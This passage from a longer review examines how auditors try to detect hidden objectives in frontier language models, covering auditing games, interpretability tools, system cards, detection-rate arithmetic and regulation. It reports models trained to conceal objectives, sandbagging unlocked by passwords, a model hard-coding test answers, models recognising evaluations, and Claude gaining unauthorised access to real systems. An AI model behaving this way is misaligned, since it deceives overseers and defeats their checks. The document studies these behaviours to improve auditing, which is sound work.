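where E is the average over many pieces of activity and h̄ is their mean. A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. For three Claude models, the score was about 0.6 to 0.8.

The most useful result, recounted by Šekrst and Geld, concerns early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes changed language in the middle of an English conversation. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. That led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. The odd behaviour was already visible, so explanation found only its cause, but that would have been difficult to find with behaviour tests alone, and anyone could check it by reading the data.

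In another case, a model ignored the result of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions indicated that it was using a stored answer, and a different method of tracing its computation led to the same conclusion.

Šekrst and Geld object to reading such descriptions as reports of what a model is thinking. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activity, but not that the description is true. Their example is a model that seems to recognise when it is being tested. When the researchers made prompts more or less realistic, the descriptions changed as expected. But they would also have changed this way if the activity represented the prompts' artificial wording or the layout of a typical benchmark. The hospital-recognising network posed a similar problem, since many differences between hospitals are correlated.

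In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin", apparently by way of an internal feature for Texas. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tested the explanation, since the answer might not have changed as predicted.

Some experiments with natural language autoencoders come close to this standard. In one, the descriptions suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to "mouse", converted both versions back into activity and added the difference to Claude's own activity. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that results like this show a causal connection, but doubt that they reveal whether the activity is a plan, a belief or something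 else.

This criticism is right about how people might misuse the descriptions. A regulator would be making a serious mistake to treat a description as reliable evidence, or to treat the absence of a worrying one as proof that the model is safe. The criticism matters less to an engineer looking for something to test, who only needs a useful lead. Anthropic says it reads the descriptions for general themes rather than individual claims, and confirms findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

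### Searching for planted objectives

Even so, the argument for looking inside a model is strong. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record of behaviour as one that never had it. Researchers use auditing games to test whether explanation can tell the two apart. One team plants a flaw in a language model and another team looks for it. The first team can also train the model to conceal the flaw, which most earlier experiments with planted cues in image models did not do.

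The best-known game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models and not to reveal this objective. Three of four teams found it. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as evidence for interpretability, because the teams with interpretability tools did better than a team without access to the training data. But the teams with the tools also had the training data, and a team that can search the data may find the objective there without understanding anything about the model's internal activity.

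*AuditBench* compares the tools more clearly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to disclose it.

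An AI agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the model, and it ended with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten was right:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
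| Forcing the first words of an answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't need access to the model's internal activity. They used a second language model to write many different prompts. Without the second model, they were no better than ordinary chat.

Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model, though they did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent recognised this scepticism in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

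Some of the failures were the agent's fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, a good hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The data scientist who explained away the jump in income at age 38 had a similar difficulty. A more capable agent might do better than Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

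The test also put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage because the agent saw only features from 50 general prompts that the researchers had chosen. If a behaviour appears only in particular conversations, its features may never become active on such prompts.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Internal tools helped on the easiest models but did slightly worse than chat alone on models given the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which kind is most like a frontier model with a real hidden objective.

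Even the best figure, 58%, overstates how well the tools work, because the scoring ignores the nine other guesses and every model had something to find. *AuditBench* therefore can't show how often an auditor would report a problem in a sound model.

### A game with innocent models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test, and the auditors did poorly. One team prepared five models. Two performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

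In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and use linear probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three models that were not sandbagging. The probes correctly flagged a sandbagger on many tests, which the auditors had not managed from the transcripts, but the distracting habits also triggered the probes.

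In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

The auditors did not use sparse autoencoders during the game. The researchers tried them afterwards, when they knew which models were guilty, and thought they showed promise. But they found no strong evidence that the auditors would have won by using them. Success after the answer is known is weak evidence in any case, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer also has to decide which of many suspicious features to pursue.

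### Comparing a model with its peers

Sparse autoencoders may do poorly partly because they produce a long list of features with no indication of which are unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, address this by learning a shared set of features from four language models. They reconstruct a fifth model's activity from these features, then train a second sparse autoencoder on whatever is left over. Features in this remainder represent something that the four reference models don't share.

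Researchers planted three odd objectives in models with about seven billion parameters, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and defending Ptolemy's astronomy. In all six runs they compared, the planted objective ranked first among the leftover features. When they tested an ordinary sparse autoencoder on Mistral for comparison, it did not rank the planted objective first. The objectives were much less subtle than most of those in *AuditBench*, and nobody had trained the models to hide them.

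The same method also produced a finding that nobody had planted. In Qwen 2.5, a public model, the leftover features included a group related to emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and arguments for putting public order above individual rights. When Wu and Che changed the strength of this group, the model's refusals and its use of law-and-order arguments changed steadily, while its answers to 100 unrelated prompts stayed the same.

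This is one of the few cases in which explanation pointed to a feature of an existing language model and an intervention confirmed that the feature affected the output. It is harder to call the feature a fault, because Wu and Che stress that the finding depends on the four reference models, and a different set might have made Qwen look ordinary. A careful comparison of the five models' answers to political questions might also have revealed the feature.

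### Simple methods that do as well

Training a sparse autoencoder can require a billion activations. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) asked whether this training reveals anything that isn't already in the training text. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. To explain an activation, an AI agent looks up the most similar stored ones and guesses what they have in common. It then subtracts that concept and searches again with the remainder.

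On Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model, this method matched or beat sparse autoencoders and activation oracles at identifying the main concepts in a text, detecting a given concept, steering the model and extracting hidden information. Its lists of concepts covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of what mattered in each text. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the database did poorly on legislation until the researchers added some legal documents, and they made no similar adjustment to the other methods. They would reply that being able to add documents is an advantage of their method, because a sparse autoencoder needs retraining to cover a new subject.

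Linear probes are simpler still, and they often do better than sparse autoencoders when the examiner already knows what to detect. In Fomin's external test, a filter using Llama's raw activity had an AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for one using sparse-autoencoder features. He cites an earlier comparison across 113 tasks in which sparse autoencoders did worse in 98% of settings. On Gemma 3, however, the sparse-autoencoder filter was more accurate (76.2% against 68.3%).

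These results weaken the case for using sparse autoencoders to detect known problems more than the case for using them to discover new ones. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should find, so it can't reveal a problem that nobody has thought of. The retrieval method can reveal such problems, so its success is a more serious challenge to sparse autoencoders.

### What laboratories report before release

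Laboratories describe their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's cards give internal explanation an unusually large role. Seth and Sankarapu think the largest of the other laboratories have moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer their models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for instance, announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority after poor results on practical tasks. OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to problematic behaviour in *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), but that was a research project, not a test that decided a release.

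The clearest example of a system card that reports tests of a model's internals is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the company's most capable model to date. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these tests, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Researchers then calculated which features had influenced particular outputs. The features had names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

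A feature with an alarming name, such as "avoiding suspicion", could be active because the model is deceiving someone or because it is reading about someone who is. An examiner can distinguish the two only by checking what the model was doing at the time, which the transcript usually already shows. When a model bypasses a security control, a behaviour test records the act, and the features can add evidence about whether the model represented it as forbidden.

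Internal methods contribute most to finding out whether a model detects that it is being tested. Models sometimes write that a situation looks like a test, and counting such remarks requires no explanation method. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic also looked for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity when the model did not mention it. Researchers then suppressed those signs to see whether behaviour changed. If a model behaves worse with the signs suppressed, its ordinary test results were too favourable, even if Šekrst and Geld are right that the activity might represent artificial wording instead of a belief.

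Anthropic's restrictions on its releases rest on different evidence. They depend on what a model can do, which laboratories measure by giving it tasks. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model could carry out cyberattacks. It later began releasing one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that Fable, the generally available form, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with Mythos available only to organisations that apply for it.

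Outside evaluators rely on behaviour even more. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, assessed whether it could automate AI research. METR used the model through Anthropic's API and also received some information, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, based mainly on one such task and on what Anthropic told it.

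There seems to be no public case of a laboratory delaying, restricting or cancelling the release of a frontier model because of something an internal explanation revealed. Explanation may well have led to repairs during training, which laboratories have little reason to announce. The translation error in the data for Opus 4.6 is known only because researchers wanted to demonstrate a new method.

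## How to design an audit of a frontier model

An auditor of a frontier model has no proven procedure to copy, but the cases so far support working in this order:

1. Choose the decision that the audit could change and the finding that would change it.
2. Secure access to the model's weights or internal activity.
3. Plant known flaws in copies of the model, and measure how often the method detects them and how often it raises false alarms.
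4. Search in bulk for leads.
5. Confirm each lead by intervention.
6. Report what the search did not find, together with the measured detection rate.

### Choosing the decision

In most of the classifier examinations, nobody had a decision to make based on the results. An auditor should therefore establish in advance who will use the audit's results, what that person has to decide, and which result would change their mind.

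An audit could inform the decision to let a model work on its developer's own code with little supervision. Public release is the more obvious decision to inform, but it may come too late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a misaligned model, meaning one with harmful aims of its own, is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through use by customers. METR (2026) likewise considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing one model at its release.

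An audit has to look for a finding that its tests can still produce. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's February 2026 report. By then, the models had reached the top of the scale on most autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. METR judged that the evidence presented did not adequately support the report's conclusion.

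A vague threshold can't settle a decision, because well-informed parties may disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

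One way to set a threshold for delaying release is to compare the loss from a delay, C, with the loss from releasing a flawed model, L. Delaying is worthwhile when the probability of a flaw exceeds C/L, assuming the delay is long enough to fix the flaw.

### Getting access

Seth and Sankarapu compare the access that AI rules implicitly assume with the access that outside evaluators routinely get, and call the shortfall the "audit gap". Evaluators can usually question a model and read documents about it, but to study how it works inside, they must also be able to record and change its internal activity. It also helps to have a copy from before safety training, so they can compare the two and see what that training changed.

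Companies don't want their weights to leak, so Seth and Sankarapu propose that auditors run their tests in a sealed computing environment. They think this is feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters but not yet for those above about 400 billion. For now, the auditor of a frontier model probably has to work on the company's own systems.

Anthropic began to allow something like this in October 2026, when it gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). An auditor with such access may still be unable to publish the evidence. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying the details could help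 other AI developers. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that it also has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

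### Planting flaws in copies

The auditor makes copies of the model and trains a hidden flaw into some of them. The other copies get similar training without the flaw. A colleague who doesn't know which is which then runs the whole search on each copy. The detection rate is the share of flawed copies that the colleague reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound copies reported by mistake.

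The sound copies should have some harmless oddities, like the habits that set off the probes in the sandbagging game. Auditors who had practised only on ordinary copies would have expected far fewer false alarms than the game produced.

The planted flaws should also vary, and the copies should learn to hide some of them, unlike the models that Wu and Che used. The *AuditBench* results suggest that a detection rate applies only to the kinds of flaw that the auditor planted, so the auditor should report the rate for each kind separately.

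A recent experiment suggests that this step can also fail when an activation oracle is built from the model being audited. The newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes how Fornasiere and colleagues trained one language model to be fixated on Italian food and another on military submarines, then built an activation oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss its own model's fixation but detected the other model's. The same pattern appeared in 20 models trained to keep a secret word.

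Suppose an auditor builds an oracle from the company's model, then plants flaws in copies of the model and finds that the oracle detects them. Any real flaw was already in the model when she built the oracle, so the oracle may have inherited it and fail to detect it. The measured detection rate would then be higher than the rate for real flaws. She could avoid this by building a new oracle from each flawed copy, or by building one from an earlier version of the model that she has reason to think is sound.

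### What a result is worth

Suppose the auditor plants a hidden objective in 20 copies and her method finds 12 of them. It also reports an objective in 2 of 20 sound copies. The detection rate d is 60% and the false-alarm rate f is 10%. Before the audit, she thinks there is a 5% chance that the real model has such an objective. This is the prior, p. After a positive result, the chance becomes

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

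and after a clean result it becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

It may be easier to imagine 1,000 models, 50 of them flawed:

| | Positive result | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 models with a positive result, 30 (24%) are flawed, compared with 20 (2.3%) of the 875 with a clean result. A positive result is still more likely than not to be a false alarm, and a clean result cuts the probability that a model is flawed by about half.

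Whether the audit is useful depends on the decision it informs. If the company would delay a release when the chance of a flaw exceeds 10%, a positive result would change its plans. If its threshold is 30%, it will release the model whatever the audit finds, so the auditor needs a better method or a different decision to inform.

Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Prior | Chance of a flaw after a positive result | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
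|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 5% | 24% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 1% | 5% | 76% | 2.1% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 83% | 0.3% |

Reducing false alarms makes a positive result much more convincing but barely affects a clean one. To make a clean result reassuring, the auditor has to raise the detection rate. That rate could be 20% if the real flaw is harder to find than the planted ones, and a clean result would then be almost no evidence that the flaw is absent.

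Forty copies are also too few to measure these rates well. Two false alarms in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32% (a 95% confidence interval). If the other numbers stay the same, the chance of a flaw after a positive result could be anywhere from 72% down to 9%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the auditor would need to test 299 sound copies with no false alarms. Few companies would pay for that many, so she should report the interval as well as the rate.

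An auditor often can't use published detection rates directly in the formula. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These rates are per response, but the auditor has to judge a whole model. If she checked 100 responses from a sound model and reported it after a single flag, she would wrongly report it 63% of the time, assuming independent errors. She needs a rule for combining responses and has to measure that rule's error rates on the copies.

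### Searching in bulk and confirming leads

An auditor can't read everything a frontier model writes, let alone its internal activity. A bulk search can cover far more, but it can still miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search identified three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, only while gathering material for METR.

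Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is a useful but weak check on the search. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four. The four were also alike, since they all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the wider search. Planting invented incidents among the transcripts would have given a better estimate of the share the search catches.

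The same two-stage design would suit a search of internal activity, with a fast filter first and a slower method for whatever it flags. The main risk is a narrow choice of prompts, which put the sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage in *AuditBench*. Even a low error rate can also produce many false leads. A reviewer who wrongly flags one item in a thousand would produce 9,200 false leads from 9.2 million items.

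Intervention tests can remove many of these leads. Suppose an intervention confirms 90% of the true findings and 20% of the false ones in the example with 1,000 models. That leaves 27 flawed models and 19 sound ones, so a confirmed finding has a 59% chance of being right, compared with 24% before the intervention. The test also rejects three real flaws, which lowers the overall detection rate to 54%.

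An intervention can show that a feature affects the model's answers, but it may not reveal what the feature represents, and more testing won't fix that. The auditor should therefore also look for separate evidence, such as the faulty translations that explained why Claude Opus 4.6 changed language.

### Reporting a clean result

"We found no hidden objective" is of little use unless readers know how likely the audit was to find one. A better report would add, "The same procedure found 12 of 20 planted objectives and wrongly reported one in 2 of 20 sound copies." Readers with different priors can then calculate for themselves how likely a hidden objective is.

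Seth and Sankarapu propose that auditors fix their thresholds and computing budget in advance and publish the results whatever the outcome. This would help reduce the bias seen in the published classifier cases, which rarely include failed searches. The detection rate would still apply only to flaws like the planted ones, so the audit report should also describe those flaws.

### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

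Most of the evidence for these steps comes from classifiers, and an auditor of a general model lacks several things that made those cases manageable.

Auditors of a classifier can check its outputs against a fixed label. If it reports pneumonia in a healthy patient, a doctor can establish that it is wrong. No test establishes in the same way that a language model has a hidden objective. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's definition of misalignment as a latent property that "need not be observable". Auditors can plant flaws in copies of a model and so know what they should find there, but they still don't know which flaws the original has.

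External tests, which use data from an outside hospital, exposed many of the shortcuts in X-ray classifiers. A general model has no obvious equivalent of an outside hospital, because its training text comes from almost everywhere and people use it for almost anything. The four cybersecurity incidents were a sort of accidental external test. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error had connected it to real systems. The incidents are hard to interpret, though, since Claude might have acted differently without those instructions.

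A shortcut is also part of the input, so an examiner can test for it by erasing a tag or swapping a marker. A hidden objective may not correspond to any particular words in a prompt. If it doesn't, the auditor has to intervene on the model's internal activity, where it is much harder to be sure that she has changed only one thing.

Language models, unlike horse detectors, may behave differently when someone is examining them. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. AISI published the finding with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of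 the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

A model can consider that a situation might be a test without behaving better because of it. But it is hard to find out whether the model behaves better, because only about 20 of 500 test cases would be left in which it did not raise the possibility, too few for a good comparison.

Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. This strengthens the case for examining the model's internal activity, which might contain signs of a flaw that its answers don't. But the weakness of behaviour tests doesn't make a sparse autoencoder or a probe any better at detecting flaws. Internal methods could have the same weakness, since the activity linked to a hidden objective might be absent whenever the model recognises a test. An auditor can check for this by training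 some of the flawed copies to behave well when a prompt looks like a test.

The reward models and misuse filters around a language model are the parts most comparable to classifiers. They have labels, and an auditor can test them on datasets that their developers left out of training.

### Whether behaviour tests can support safety claims

Seth and Sankarapu think behaviour tests are good evidence for some claims, such as that a model has a particular ability or that its bias stays within certain limits. They think such tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because the model might conceal one during testing.

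Defenders of behaviour tests reply that regulators rarely demand certainty. Aviation and medical regulators accept estimates of risk, and AI companies could provide such estimates by combining many tests in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, neither of which is true of frontier models yet.

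Another objection is that internal methods could replace one weak form of assurance with another that only looks more scientific. To guard against this, Seth and Sankarapu would require agreement between a probe, an intervention and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Agreement would help, but it would be weaker evidence than it seems if all three methods misread the same internal activity. Their proposed trial also tests claims such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", which behaviour tests can already check fairly well. Even a successful trial would leave open the question of hidden objectives.

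In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's tests could miss misaligned reasoning. In a later METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as fairly lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

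Behaviour tests supported the safety claim here that the models couldn't cause a catastrophe, not that they wouldn't try. Seth and Sankarapu make roughly the same distinction. The argument will weaken as models improve, and it already depends on models not hiding their abilities. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger hidden abilities among the limitations of its own assessment.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the published alignment tests. These problems are a better reason for auditors to publish their error rates than to wait, since auditors can only learn those rates by trying their methods on models with known flaws.

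### What the rules provide for

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate and stress-test them, but it does not require an outside audit. Seth and Sankarapu judge that the article assumes only behaviour tests and documents. The European Commission can go further under Article 92, which lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the Commission has been able to use its powers since 2 August 2026. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

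The main federal commitments in the United States are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have to negotiate access before those standards exist.

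California's SB-53 is binding, but it relies on disclosure and incident reports. Seth and Sankarapu point out that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required an outside party to assess a model's safety. SB-53 dropped that requirement, though it still asks companies to address catastrophic risks.
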